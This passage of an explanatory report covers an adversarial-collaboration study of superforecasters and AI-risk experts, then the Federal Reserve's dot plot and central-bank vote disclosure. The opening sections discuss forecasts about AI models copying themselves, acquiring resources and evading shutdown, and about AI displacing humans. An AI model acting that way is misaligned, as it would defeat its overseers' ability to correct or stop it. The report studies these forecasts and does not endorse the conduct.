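That made it the most divergent crux in the study. Riley, a worried participant, would lower a 30% estimate to 15% if the researchers became less worried and raise it to about 34% if they did not. Claire, a sceptic, would stay at 0.0000001% either way. Both thought the researchers would probably not change their estimates that much, so the gap between Riley and Claire was more likely to widen.

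Six questions scored zero for the median person in both camps. They included whether US economic growth would average at least 4% a year and whether AI would become a partisan issue. Wording may explain some of the zeros. Both camps thought it important whether AI systems with different goals would all seek things like resources and self-preservation as means to those goals. But a question about four peer-reviewed demonstrations of this scored zero, and one worried participant said such demonstrations would not be very hard to produce.

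### The crux that narrowed the gap most

The best convergent crux was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could devise effective strategies for copying themselves, acquire resources, and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. Counting its quick and in-depth versions together, this question was the strongest convergent crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a worried participant. No other question was the strongest for more than seven pairs.

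Even so, the researchers expected it to remove only about 5% of the disagreement between Blake and Yael, the median pair on this question. All of that reduction comes from a "no" answer, since a "yes" would push the two further apart.

Some pairs could expect to narrow their disagreement much more. Flint, a sceptic at 1.1%, gave the event a 1% chance, and Riley gave it 55%. Riley's forecast would rise to 35% after a "yes" and fall to about 24% after a "no", while Flint's would hardly change. With the compromise probability calculated as before, about 10% here, their gap would shrink from 28.9 points to 23.9 on average. On the institute's own measure, learning the answer would remove 23% of their disagreement.

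The Forecasting Research Institute claims in its summary that people who disagree a lot probably have no single question that would bring them much closer, because otherwise they would already disagree less. That holds for two people who think the event is about equally likely, but Flint and Riley disagreed about how likely it was.

The worried experts also disagreed among themselves about what a "yes" would mean. Some would become more worried because dangerous AI was arriving sooner than they had thought, while others would be reassured that evaluators had caught the problem in time. Nearly all the sceptics thought the three abilities would probably be dangerous. The exception was James, who pointed out that models might have them only in a weak form and that the discovery would lead people to strengthen safeguards.

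### Agreement over a thousand years

The third explanation was that the camps expected different things in the longer run. A participant suggested asking about a wider range of harms over a longer period, and the answers came much closer together. The list covered extinction, the loss of half the population, and average well-being falling below 4 on a 10-point scale, when caused by AI or its misuse. These are the median chances of at least one of them happening in each period:

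| Period | Sceptics | Worried |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| None by 3023 | 70% | 60% |

The sceptics gave a 30% chance of at least one of these outcomes within a thousand years, and the worried camp gave 40% (last row). The columns don't add to 100% because the figures are medians. On this evidence, both camps take AI seriously as a danger but expect it at different times.

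The two camps may agree less than they seem to, because they could be worried about different items on the list. The median estimate of the chance that an AI deliberately causes extinction before 2100 was 0.02% among the sceptics and 12% in the worried camp. But the sceptics were slightly more worried about people using AI in ways that make life much worse, at 4% compared with 2%. Also, no one has a track record of forecasting a thousand years ahead.

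The difference in timing was clearest when participants gave a date by which AI would have displaced humans as the main force shaping the future and would hold as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The worried camp's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Three sceptics answered "never". Some participants did not think such a displacement would necessarily be bad.

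The sceptics' date is surprising because they also gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100. Asked to explain the gap of several centuries, they said the remaining few per cent of tasks could be important and very hard to automate, as with self-driving cars. They also expected robots to lag behind software, which would limit an AI system's control over physical resources. They gave a 20% chance, compared with the worried camp's 4%, that powerful AI would exist by 2100 but not be in wide use, perhaps because it cost too much or governments held it back.

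The camps disagreed about AI goals as well as timing. Sceptics argued that only a small share of the goals an AI might have would give it a reason to kill everyone. The worried camp replied that a system pursuing almost any ambitious goal could use the resources that people depend on, and might see people as a threat to its plans.

More research on economic growth would probably not settle these questions. Participants estimated the probability that world output would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2070. The worried camp's estimates ranged from 15% to 75% and the sceptics' from 0.1% to 11.2%. But across both camps, ten people would become more worried if it happened, eight would become less worried, and four would not change their forecasts. Some thought such growth would show that people could control powerful AI, while others thought it would show how powerful the AI had become.

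### What counts as an extraordinary claim?

The last explanation was that the camps thought differently about the future in general. Both accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics thought it was the claim that humanity would die out this century after surviving for hundreds of thousands of years. The worried camp found it extraordinary to claim that humanity would be safe alongside something more intelligent, given that humans had wiped out large mammals on most continents after arriving there.

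Teshi, a worried participant, described the difference as one between "default-success" and "default-failure". Suppose five independent events each have a 50% chance of happening. If a catastrophe requires all five, its probability is 1 in 32, or about 3%. If survival requires all five, the probability of catastrophe is 31 in 32, or about 97%. The two camps could agree on every probability and still reach opposite conclusions, because one had listed what catastrophe requires and the other what survival requires.

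Rosenberg and colleagues also found the worried camp more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary said this could be special pleading unless the worried camp reasoned the same way about other subjects, which the study didn't test. Another replied that anyone predicting a break with history has to explain why the future will be different, and so needs a longer argument than someone who expects more of the same.

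In a third, harsher objection, the reader wrote that long arguments about the future usually turn out to be wrong, so when one fails to persuade careful people with good forecasting records, that is a strong sign it isn't good enough. The reader added that people in AI safety have more reason to be biased, since they would be among the most important people in history if they were right. These are reasonable points, but the study is weak evidence for the first. The researchers chose sceptics whose forecasts had stayed below 1% in the tournament, so the sceptical camp excluded any superforecaster whom the arguments had already pushed above that level.

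### How much can 22 people show?

The researchers chose people for their disagreement, so the gap between 0.12% and 20% isn't representative of superforecasters or AI experts in general. The funder, Open Philanthropy, also recommended many of the worried participants and much of the sceptics' reading, and under the rules for the ultimate question, a panel of its researchers would decide whether AI had caused a catastrophe. Rosenberg and colleagues partly justify this reliance on the funder by pointing to complaints that the tournament's experts could not make the case for AI risk well. Recruiting people Open Philanthropy trusted was a sensible way to find good advocates, but it also made the worried camp less varied.

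The sample is smaller than the 121 pairs suggest, because each person appears in eleven of them. The rankings of most questions could easily change with different participants. The researchers also found differences within each camp, and said they were probably measuring many sets of views about AI risk rather than two.

Individual answers could also be unstable. In the quick round, the median worried participant said they would raise their forecast to 37% if AI caused two growing disasters before 2030. After about an hour's thought, the median was 17%, which meant that an event they had treated as one of the worst signs was now mildly reassuring. Answers after the longer consideration ranged from 6% to 90%. Worried participants had also said that particular AI policies would not affect their forecasts much, but three of them lowered their forecasts during the project when policymakers began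 to pay attention.

Social pressure might have kept participants from changing their views, because anyone who switched sides could lose the respect of colleagues, and each camp cared a good deal about what its own members thought. Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that participants were using their peers as a source of information, but admit they can't separate the two explanations. They also noticed that sceptics met deadlines more often and spent longer on each question. They suggested studying whether personality affects views on AI, though none of these observations shows which camp is right.

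The lack of agreement is not so unusual. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had worked with their opponents on joint studies, and asked whether either side had changed its beliefs. About 34% said yes, 24% said no, and 41% said it was complicated. This last group often said that the work had shown when each side's theory held. The AI participants had only each other's arguments and the news to learn from, without a new experiment.

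### Waiting for the leading crux

Most of the project's questions have deadlines in 2030. The leading crux could resolve "yes" earlier, but it can't resolve "no" before 31 December 2030. For pairs like Blake and Yael, the expected narrowing of their disagreement depends on a "no".

The answer counts as "yes" only if an evaluator concludes that leading models have all three abilities. METR's 2026 results on the length of software tasks that AI can complete don't meet this standard, because a system might finish long tasks without being able to copy itself or evade shutdown. An incident in which an AI system escaped from a test would not be enough either, unless an evaluator also concluded that leading models could acquire resources and keep themselves running.

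Even the published criteria are open to dispute. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on LessWrong thought one criterion was much harder to meet than the rest for models that need specialised hardware, because meeting it would take a team of human engineers. If evaluators apply a standard that strict, models could be dangerous well before the evaluators answer "yes".

A clear answer would leave most of the dispute unresolved. After a "yes", the sceptics' median forecast of U would be 1% and the worried experts' would be 25%, and after a "no" they would be 0.1% and about 23%.

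Two of the superforecasters in the conditional-tree study had already raised their forecasts by early 2024, but both were still far below the worried camp's 20%.

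## What has the Federal Reserve's dot plot taught about publishing individual forecasts?

Nobody can score most of the questions in the AI exercises before 2030. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, has published its policymakers' individual views on interest rates since January 2012, so economists can already compare those views with what happened and measure how readers reacted.

The Federal Reserve publishes its policymakers' views on interest rates four times a year in a chart known as the dot plot, part of its Summary of Economic Projections (SEP). Up to 19 people contribute: the seven governors in Washington and the presidents of the twelve regional Reserve Banks. They all attend the meetings of the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets a target range for the federal funds rate, the interest rate on overnight loans between banks. Each person marks the rate they consider appropriate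 at the end of the current year, at the end of each of the next two or three years, and in the longer run. The chart shows a column of unnamed dots for each date. The Fed reveals who made which projection only after five years, according to the San Francisco Fed's *The Evolution of Disagreement in the Dot Plot* (2023).

A dot combines a forecast with a policy preference. The Federal Reserve's *Summary of Economic Projections* (2025) explains that participants give the most likely outcomes for growth, unemployment and inflation, and the interest rates they themselves think appropriate. Someone who expects the committee to cut rates, but thinks a cut would be a mistake, should therefore mark the higher rate. The newsletter Open Banker complains that readers regularly mistake the medians for a consensus forecast and a commitment to follow it.

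The dot plot gives all 19 participants equal weight, although only twelve vote at any meeting and the chair has more influence than the rest. The median dot can therefore differ from the median voter's view.

### Reading the chart of June 2026

In June 2026 the target range was 3.50% to 3.75%. The chart records a range by its midpoint, so a policymaker who wanted no change by the end of the year put a dot at 3.625%. investingLive (2026) counted the dots for that date:

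| Rate at the end of 2026 | Change from June | Policymakers |
|---|---|---|
| 3.375% | One cut | 1 |
| 3.625% | None | 8 |
| 3.875% | One rise | 3 |
| 4.125% | Two rises | 5 |
| 4.375% | Three rises | 1 |

The published median was 3.8%, up from 3.4% in March. The ninth and tenth of the 18 dots were at 3.625% and 3.875%, so the median, halfway between them, was 3.75%, which rounds to 3.8%. ActionForex's *Warsh's Debut as Fed Chair Ushers in a Hawkish Hold* (2026) took this as a sign that the next move could be a rise. But no policymaker had marked 3.75%, just as nobody had given Nordhaus's 3.6%, and the most common answer was no change.

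Kevin Warsh, who had become chair in May, did not submit a dot. The median would have been 3.625% if he had marked no change or a cut, and 3.875% if he had marked any rise. A newspaper could therefore have reported either "no change" or "one rise" depending on his dot alone, even though the other 18 members' views were the same.

*Fed chief Warsh skips rate-path ‘dot,’ launches communications review* (Saphir, 2026) reported that Warsh described the projections as evenly split between people who wanted a hold or a cut and people who thought a rise necessary. The count was nine to nine, but six of the nine who wanted higher rates wanted more than one rise, while only one person on the other side wanted a cut. Readers of the whole chart could see that larger rises had a good deal of support.

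In September the Fed raised the rate by a quarter of a point, its first rise since 2023. In that month's projections, 16 of 18 policymakers expected at least one more rise before the end of the year, according to cash.ch's *Fed legt Zinspause ein* (2026), a Swiss news report. By 1 December, prediction markets put the chance of a rise on 9 December at about 97%, according to *Fed unter Warsh* (2026), an article on a German investors' site. With that rise, the rate would end the year at 4.125%, where five of the June dots had been. Here the median left out the part of the chart that came closest to events, but a single case can't show that the split is usually a better guide than the median.

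Even the full chart doesn't show which dots belong to voters. Without a dot from Warsh, the June chart had eleven dots from voters and seven from non-voters, so anywhere from two to all nine of the people who wanted a rise could have had a vote.

The dot plot also leaves out how sure each person is. Joseph Tracy points out in *Blurring the Dots to Enhance the Picture* (2026) that a dot hides the range of values its owner has in mind, much like a best guess from Nordhaus's survey without the 10th and 90th percentiles. Readers can therefore mistake agreement for certainty. In June 2020, three months into the pandemic, the dots were almost identical because everyone saw the need for very low rates. Yet the San Francisco Fed found that policymakers disagreed a lot that year about growth and unemployment, and hardly anyone could have been confident about either.

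### Forecasts that readers can't link

The chart's main design flaw is that readers cannot match a person's rate dot to the same person's forecasts for the economy. In June 2026 the median forecasts for the year were 2.2% growth, 4.3% unemployment and 3.6% inflation. Perhaps nobody forecast that combination, as may also be the case with the camps' medians in the AI exercises.

Suppose the Fed publishes the forecasts of two policymakers, A and B. One expects inflation of 2.5% and the other 3.5%. There is a rate dot at 3.6% and another at 4.1%. The dots could belong to them in two ways:

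| Policymaker | Expected inflation | Rate, first possibility | Rate, second possibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.5% | 3.6% | 4.1% |
| B | 3.5% | 4.1% | 3.6% |

In the first case, the two may agree about policy and disagree about where inflation is heading, so new price data could lead them to agree. In the second case, A wants the higher rate despite expecting less inflation. Perhaps A dislikes inflation more than B does, or expects less of it because of the higher rate. The published chart looks the same in both cases, but investors would want to know which one is true, because the policymakers would respond differently to the same news.

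The rest of the Fed's communication does little to explain the dots. Bill English (2025), in *Discussion of "Improving Fed Communication"*, noted that the Summary of Economic Projections has no explanatory text, the statement after each meeting is brief, and what the chair explains at the press conference depends on the questions.

The flaw also limits research. To find out why policymakers disagree about interest rates, the San Francisco Fed built an index from the average distance between the dots and their median. The index is zero when policymakers agree completely and one when disagreement matches its pre-pandemic average. Disagreement was high in the chart's early years, lower in the second half of the 2010s, almost zero in mid-2020 and above average again by the first half of 2023. Policymakers nearly always disagreed more about later years than about the current one.

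The researchers then tested how well disagreement about the economy explained disagreement about rates. It explained about a third, and only disagreement about inflation had a clear connection. They concluded that other factors, such as policy preferences, play a larger part. They may be right, but they had recent economic forecasts only as ranges. A range depends entirely on the two most extreme answers, so it is a crude measure of disagreement, and a better one might have explained more. With linked forecasts, the researchers could have checked directly whether the people who expected more inflation also wanted higher rates.

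### Ways to repair it

The simplest fix is to publish each participant's answers together. The economics blog Money and Banking proposes a table that puts each person's path for interest rates beside their forecasts for inflation and the rest of the economy. The rows could stay anonymous, but a full row would be easier to trace than a single dot because policymakers discuss the economy in speeches. In Brookings' survey of Fed watchers, *Federal Reserve Communications* (2026), one respondent wanted the forecasts linked so that the public could make sense of them. Peter Ireland of Boston College thought the projections already served their purpose of presenting a range of views, and saw little value in making them longer or more complex.

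An AI survey usually has less reason than the Federal Reserve to hide which answers came from the same person. Its respondents seldom run the institutions they are making forecasts about. Publishing each respondent's answers together, without names, would let readers see whether the people who expect powerful AI soon are also the ones who expect a catastrophe.

Linked rows would still leave some ambiguity. In the second case above, A's forecast of 2.5% inflation assumes A's preferred rate and B's forecast of 3.5% assumes B's, so the rows don't show what A would expect at B's rate. The Fed would have to ask for conditional forecasts, for example by giving everyone the same scenario and asking what rate they would set. If inflation stayed at 3.5% and A would raise rates but B would not, they clearly disagree about policy. A proposal by Bordo, Levin and Levy, discussed in Money and Banking,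 would have the committee publish illustrative responses to several such scenarios.

Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Fed when it introduced the dot plot, went further in *Improving Fed communications* (2025), proposing that the Fed publish a short quarterly report along with its decision. Fed staff would lead the report, forecast the main economic variables, and explain their assumptions and what was driving the outlook. They would also analyze selected alternative scenarios, and policymakers would help choose which ones to release. Because one forecasting process would produce all the numbers, the forecasts for growth, inflation and interest rates would be consistent with each other, which a set of medians may not be.

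The report would represent the staff's view, though, which policymakers might not share. Bernanke would have preferred a consensus forecast from the committee, but in a 2012 experiment members found it hard to agree on one in the time available. Other slides from the conference session on his proposal, posted by the Federal Reserve (2025), include the question of what policymakers would think of the staff forecast and a recommendation to give less prominence to the medians and more to uncertainty and alternative scenarios.

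In Yung's *Fed Scenarios May Not Offer Clarity, Officials Say*, Reserve Bank presidents Mary Daly, Beth Hammack and Raphael Bostic doubted that the plan was practical because 19 people would struggle to agree on the scenarios and perhaps on the probability of each. Hammack added that the public might not understand the result. The Conversable Economist (2025), a blog, describes the proposal as sensible on the whole but raises the concern that published forecasts and scenarios would invite political lobbying and accusations about the Fed's motives.

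The first objection is weaker if the staff choose the scenarios and each policymaker answers separately, as superforecasters did for the conditional trees. The nineteen policymakers would not have to agree on anything, but they would have to answer more questions, and readers would have much more to take in.

### How accurate are the dots, and who relies on them?

*Anchored to the Dot Plot* (Engstrom, 2026) found that, at many horizons, the dot plot's projections of the federal funds rate had smaller errors than the consensus of private forecasters, standard statistical models and several measures based on market prices. Journalists are often more critical. Liz Hoffman (2026), in *The Fed’s forecasts keep missing, so it may stop making them*, argues that the Fed has been a bad forecaster for some time and that the chart is more trouble than it's worth. Both can be right, because forecasts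 that are often wrong can still have smaller errors than the alternatives.

This success is weak evidence about expert forecasting in general. Policymakers set the rate they are projecting, so part of their advantage must come from knowing their own intentions. No AI researcher has similar control over whether AI causes a catastrophe.

Engstrom also found a cost. The Fed updates the projections only once a quarter, and private forecasters seem to rely on them after they have gone stale. Suppose the last median was 4%, but news since then implies a rate of 5%. A forecaster who gives the old median a quarter of the weight will predict

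0.25 × 4% + 0.75 × 5% = 4.75%.

The forecast has moved in the right direction but not far enough. If many people adjust too little, their errors become predictable, because when their forecasts are above the old median, the rate will tend to turn out even higher than they forecast. Engstrom found a pattern like this in surveys of forecasters, and a weaker one in market prices, after allowing for the state of the economy and other known sources of forecast error.

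AI forecasts may have the same problem, since surveys appear less often than the dot plot and people quote them for years. Publishing more often might help. In the Brookings survey, Eric Swanson of the University of California, Irvine, recommended that the Fed release projections after every meeting, or eight times a year.

### Do markets use the spread or only the median?

D'Amico, King and Torralba measured how investors react to a new chart in the Chicago Fed's *How Do Market Expectations React to the FOMC Dot Plot?* (2026), which the New York Fed also issued as a staff report. For the charts from September 2015 to June 2026, they took the published median and subtracted the median that market participants had predicted in a survey. They then compared this surprise with the change that day in the interest rate traders expected for the same future date, which they worked out from financial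 contracts. In simplified form, their equation is

change in the expected rate = α + β × surprise.

β would be 1 if traders treated the median as a promise and 0 if they ignored the chart. The estimate was 0.22, with a standard error of 0.04. A median 25 basis points higher than expected (a basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point) therefore raised the rate that traders expected by about 5 basis points. The estimate for the half hour around the release was almost the same, 0.20, so news from the press conference doesn't explain the result.

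In a model of a 25-basis-point surprise about the rate two years ahead, market expectations rose by 5 points at first, and the rise grew to about 18 points over the next two quarters. The Fed's median eventually settled at the same level, so the Fed and the market had moved towards each other. These estimates are uncertain, with 90% confidence intervals that gradually widened to about 40 points, and the evidence that the actual rate ended up higher at all was weak.

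Slow learning could reconcile the small first reaction with Engstrom's finding that people rely too much on the dots. Traders take in only part of a new chart at first, and forecasters move only partly away from it once it is old. Andrew Martinez and Sinclair (2026), in *When the Fed Reveals Its Hand*, describe a related pattern. A new set of projections makes the surprise from a meeting larger, and then anchors private expectations at meetings where no new projections are released.

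D'Amico and colleagues also tested what traders learn from the rate dots. If traders learned only that the Fed expected higher inflation or faster growth, the dots' effect should disappear once the equation includes surprises in those forecasts. The effect fell only from 0.23 to 0.20, so traders seem to learn mainly how policymakers would respond to a given economy. The published chart makes this hard to see because it doesn't link each policymaker's rate forecast to their inflation and growth forecasts. Linking them better might make the chart more useful for what traders already try to learn from it.

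D'Amico and colleagues tested whether traders reacted differently to a surprise in the median when the middle half of the dots covered a wider range, and found little difference. Perhaps disagreement doesn't make the median less informative, or perhaps traders don't pay much attention to the disagreement. The test can't show whether traders use the spread in other ways, such as noticing a group of dots far above the rest, and D'Amico and colleagues accept that the median may not capture everything traders learn.

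The June 2026 release shows why the effect of individual forecasts is hard to isolate. Before the release, futures prices implied 20 basis points of rate rises by the end of the year. Afterwards, they implied 30. In MNI's *Fed Dots To Show Steady Rates For 2026*, published days earlier, a former Fed staffer expected only a "handful" of policymakers to call for rises. If investors also expected the median to show no change, it surprised them by about 12 points, and futures would usually have moved by 2 or 3 points instead of 10. Traders may have reacted to the six policymakers who wanted at least two rises. However, the Fed also removed a hint about future cuts from its statement that day, which could explain the difference just as well.

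There is good evidence that markets use the dot plot's median but poor evidence that they use its spread. Publishing individual forecasts doesn't ensure that readers will use more than the median.

### Should the Fed keep the chart?

In June 2026, Warsh encouraged his colleagues to keep submitting projections but said he would not submit his own while the SEP kept its current structure. He has long argued that forward guidance, or telling the public where rates are likely to go, ties policymakers to a path when the economy changes. According to *Fed-Zinserhöhung am 9. Dezember* (2026), a German guide for investors, he thinks this guidance kept the Fed on the wrong course for too long in 2021 and 2022. The Corner's *Kevin Warsh abandons forward guidance* (2026) reports that he also wants markets to respond to economic data, not to guesses about the Fed's response.

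The Cato Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, gives September 2025 as an example of guidance going wrong. In its view, inflation data then supported holding rates or raising them slightly, but the Fed had already firmly signalled a cut.

The evidence is better for Warsh's complaint about markets than for his complaint about policymakers. He has said fewer signals would give the Fed a clearer picture of the economy. If investors copy the Fed's projections, a policymaker who looks to market prices for independent information will partly see the committee's own opinion. Engstrom's results suggest that some copying happens, though more among surveyed forecasters than in market prices.

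It is less clear that publishing the dots makes members stick to their forecasts. Warsh himself joked in June that his colleagues had filled in their projections using pencils with "big erasers". Half of them expected no rate rise in 2026 at that point. By September the committee had raised rates, and nearly all of them expected another rise. This is only one year of evidence, and it can't show whether publication affects what members are willing to say.

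Most people who want to keep the chart also want to improve it. Money and Banking argues that observers find the Fed hard to understand because it publishes too little about how it makes decisions, and that the public should be able to see if the committee has no coherent approach. The blog also quotes the previous chair, Jerome Powell, as saying of the dot plot, "you can't beat something with nothing". American Banker's *Fed's Waller backs change to 'dot plot' economic outlook* reports that Fed governor Christopher Waller supports changes but thinks ending the projections would suggest the Fed was "hiding something".

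The Fed will also hold fewer rate-setting meetings, with seven in 2027 and six in 2028 instead of eight. William English, a former senior Fed official, says that "the longer the gap, the more communication does matter." Donald Kohn, a former vice chair, argues that clearer signals could help the Fed avoid unusually large moves, because markets can't adjust in advance to worries the Fed never voices. Kelty reports both views in *Silence by Trump’s Fed chief risks rattling markets*.

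A review under Powell had already considered changing the projections, as Campbell reported in *Fed to reconsider how it communicates monetary policy this fall*. Warsh set up a new task force of Fed staff and outside experts, and said in June that he would not be surprised to see a new framework by the end of the year. In October he said probably only some of his five task forces would finish on time, according to the Financial Express's *US Fed keeps rates unchanged*.

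On 12 November the Federal Reserve (2026) released a revised calendar for 2027. The old version marked the March, June and September meetings with asterisks to show that policymakers would submit projections. 김 (2026) points out in a Korean report, *미 연준, 2027년 금리 결정 7번만…10월 회의는 '전략 토론'*, that the asterisks are gone. The Fed may simply be waiting for the review, which covers whether to keep publishing the dots.

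At the start of December 2026, the task force had yet to make its proposals, and new projections were due at the meeting on 8 and 9 December. Warsh had said on 28 October that he did not plan to submit a dot, but the other 18 policymakers were still submitting theirs.

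## Do published votes inform outsiders, and do they change how members behave?

The Federal Reserve names the members who cast each vote, but the dots on its chart are anonymous. A vote is cruder than a projection, because a member can only accept the proposed interest rate or object to it. However, votes have a longer history, and central banks publish them in quite different ways. This has allowed economists to study whether outsiders learn from votes, and whether members behave differently when they know that outsiders will read what they said.

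Practice in late 2026 ranges from almost complete disclosure to none:

| Central bank | Votes | Members' reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of England | Every member's vote, by name, with the decision | A short named statement from each member |
| Riksbank (Sweden) | Names of members who enter a reservation against the decision | Named contributions in the minutes |
| Federal Reserve | The count and the dissenters' names, with the decision | Unnamed in the minutes three weeks later, named in transcripts after five years |
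| Reserve Bank of Australia | The count only, since 2025 | Unnamed in the minutes |
| European Central Bank | None | Unnamed in an account about four weeks later |

Some of these rules have changed recently. According to CME Group, the Bank of England has released its minutes and votes alongside the decision only since August 2015. Reuters reported that it added the individual statements in November 2025. The Federal Reserve's statement of April 2026 listed the members who voted in favour, but the one in October named only those against.

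Most members of the European Central Bank's Governing Council run national central banks. One argument for keeping their votes secret is that, if the votes were public, people at home could press them to vote for whatever suited their own country. Otmar Issing, the bank's first chief economist, defended its approach in 1999 against Willem Buiter, then on the Bank of England's committee, who argued that the public can't hold officials to account without knowing how they voted.

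### Two votes of 10 to 2

On 28 October 2026 the Federal Reserve's committee voted 10 to 2 to keep its target range at 3.75% to 4%. According to the statement, reprinted in Dow Jones Newswires' *DOKUMENTATION/Begleittext zum Beschluss der US-Notenbank* (2026), the dissenters, Lisa Cook and Beth Hammack, both preferred a quarter-point rise. A year earlier the committee had voted 10 to 2 for a quarter-point cut. Stephen Miran dissented because he wanted a cut twice as large, and Jeffrey Schmid because he wanted no cut (Federal Reserve, 2025). The vote counts were the same, but the dissenters agreed with each other only in 2026.

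Readers learn still more when votes are published with names. *For the first time since 1992, a Fed governor and president dissented* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Hammack's vote did not surprise the economist Laura Ullrich, who had heard Hammack explain her views two weeks earlier. Cook's vote did surprise Ullrich, because Cook had never dissented since joining the board in 2022.

An invented example shows why that matters. Suppose a reader sees a 50% chance of a rise at the next meeting. One member dissents in favour of a rise at 60% of the meetings just before a rise and at 40% of other meetings, so this member's dissent should raise the reader's estimate only to 60%. A second member does so at 10% of the meetings just before a rise and at 1% of other meetings, so the second member's dissent should raise the estimate to 91%. An anonymous count would hide which of the two had dissented. Nobody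 can estimate such rates for Cook from a single dissent, but the principle explains the interest in hers.

Still, the count made the committee look more united than it was. The Standard's *'Almost all' Fed policymakers saw further interest rate hikes as likely* reports that, according to the minutes released three weeks later, almost all participants expected to need further rises, so the dispute was mostly about timing. RTTNews' *Fed Minutes Confirm Most Officials Expect Further Rate Hikes* (2026) adds that a few of those who supported the hold thought it a "close call". Timiraos's *Fed-Vertreter sahen bei Zinspause im Oktober künftig höhere Zinsen* (2026), which covers the same minutes, indicates that the group favouring an immediate rise may also have included people without a vote.

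Christopher Waller's case shows how little a single vote can reveal. He voted with the majority in October, but on 18 November, The Standard reports, he told a television interviewer that the Fed should raise rates by half a point in December. That was twice the increase either October dissenter had asked for.

### Do split votes predict the next move?

Petra Gerlach-Kristen (2004) tested this for the Bank of England in *Is the MPC's Voting Record Informative about Future UK Monetary Policy?* She measured the "skew" of each vote, which is the average of the rates that members voted for minus the rate the committee chose:

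skew = (1/n) × Σ rⱼ − r,

where rⱼ is the rate member j voted for, r is the rate chosen, and n is the number of voters. In October 2026, two of the Fed's twelve voters wanted a rate 25 basis points higher, so the skew was 2 × 25/12, or about 4 basis points. In October 2025 it was zero, because the two dissents cancelled.

Gerlach-Kristen found that an interest rate rise was more likely at the next meeting after a positive skew in the votes, and a cut was more likely after a negative skew. This held even after she allowed for what market interest rates already implied, so the votes contained information that investors did not already have.

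Roman Horváth, Kateřina Šmídková and Jan Zápal (2012) extended the test to the Czech Republic, Hungary, Poland, Sweden and the UK in *Central Banks' Voting Records and Future Policy*. They first simulated a committee whose members each receive an imperfect signal about the right interest rate. Rates usually move in quarter-point steps, so a decision to hold can mean that nobody wanted a change or that the committee came within a vote of making one. The vote split distinguishes these cases, but only if members vote on their own signals. When the simulated members adjusted to the chair's view before voting, their votes were much less informative. The data from the five countries best fitted the version in which members voted independently, and the voting records helped predict policy in all five.

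Recent votes show both the use of the measure and its limits. The table gives the skew in basis points.

| Meeting | Decision and dissents | Skew | Next change in the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of England, November 2025 | Hold; four for a cut | −11 | Cut, December 2025 |
| Bank of England, February 2026 | Hold; four for a cut | −11 | Rise, November 2026 |
| Federal Reserve, April 2026 | Hold; one for a cut, three against the wording | −2 | Rise, September 2026 |
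| Federal Reserve, July 2026 | Hold; three for a rise | +6 | Rise, September 2026 |

The first row is a clear example. The Bank of England's *Bank Rate maintained at 4%* (2025) records a vote of 5 to 4, so one person could change the outcome. Analysts had already identified the governor, Andrew Bailey, as that person, and the new individual statements supported them. Davis (2025), in *MNI BOE Review*, took the statements to mean that only Bailey had found the decision difficult, and expected him to back a cut soon. Bailey switched in December, and the cut passed by 5 to 4 (Bank of England, *Monetary Policy Summary, December 2025*, 2025).

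In February the committee again voted 5 to 4 to hold rates, according to the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Summary, February 2026* (2026). War in the Middle East pushed up energy prices, and the next change was a rise rather than a cut. Readers can use a split vote to learn what members would do if the economy stayed roughly as they expected, but not to predict a shock that members don't foresee.

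The April vote misleads for another reason. The Federal Reserve (2026) recorded that Hammack, Neel Kashkari and Lorie Logan agreed with holding the rate but objected to language that hinted at cuts. The skew leaves them out because they did not ask for a different rate, so it points towards a cut. Anyone who read the reasons could see that three of the four dissenters leaned the other way. The same three voted for a rise in July, one meeting before the committee raised the rate.

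Before the July meeting, markets had already fully priced in a rise by September, according to minutes from the Federal Reserve (2026), so the July dissents don't clearly deserve credit for predicting that rise. The Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2026) for September attribute the later shift in expectations partly to the committee's communications and partly to inflation data, so they don't isolate the effect of the votes.

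The two dissents in October also had little visible effect on markets. Geo News' *Fed keeps rates unchanged as strong growth and stubborn inflation complicate outlook* (2026) reports that traders slightly reduced their bets on further rises. Comments by members had a larger effect. After September's rise, investors put the chance of another in October above 70%, but Mint's *Fed holds rates, says more data will help next decision* reports that it fell below 30% after two senior members said the September move had bought the committee time. When members explain their views constantly between meetings, a vote provides less new information than it did in the years that Gerlach-Kristen studied.

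A bare vote count is even harder to interpret. In Australia's first published vote, in July 2025, six members backed holding the rate and three did not. The governor had to explain that they differed over timing rather than direction, and the bank cut the rate in August. Britain's vote of November 2026 could also have misled people. Popowicz (2026), in *Bank of England makes first rate hike since 2023*, reports a shift from 3–6 to 8–1 in favour of a quarter-point rise. The one dissenter, Catherine Mann, wanted a half-point rise, as News' *Bank of England raises interest rate to 4%, sees inflation reaching 5%* (2026) explains, but the count alone makes her look like an opponent of raising rates. Danske Bank's investor review, *Bank of England* (2026), shows that the eight who agreed on the rate held different views about what should come next.

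### The tapes of 1993

The Federal Reserve accidentally created something close to an experiment on whether publicity changes what committee members say. Its staff taped meetings to help them write the minutes, and most members assumed that no full record survived. In autumn 1993, under pressure from Congress, the chair, Alan Greenspan, disclosed that staff had kept transcripts going back to 1976. The Fed agreed to publish them with a five-year delay. Researchers could then compare what members said before and after they knew that the public would eventually read their words.

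The votes left out much of the disagreement recorded in the transcripts. In *The FOMC: Preferences, Voting, and Consensus* (2005), Ellen Meade coded members' remarks and found that they disagreed with Greenspan's proposal about 30% of the time in discussion but voted against it only 7.5% of the time.

Meade and David Stasavage (2008) used the same kind of coding in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*. For each meeting, they recorded whether a member voiced agreement or disagreement with the interest rate Greenspan proposed. After 1993, members became less likely to voice disagreement. This before-and-after comparison is evidence of conformity, but the economy of the mid-1990s also differed from that of the years before, and perhaps members had less to disagree about.

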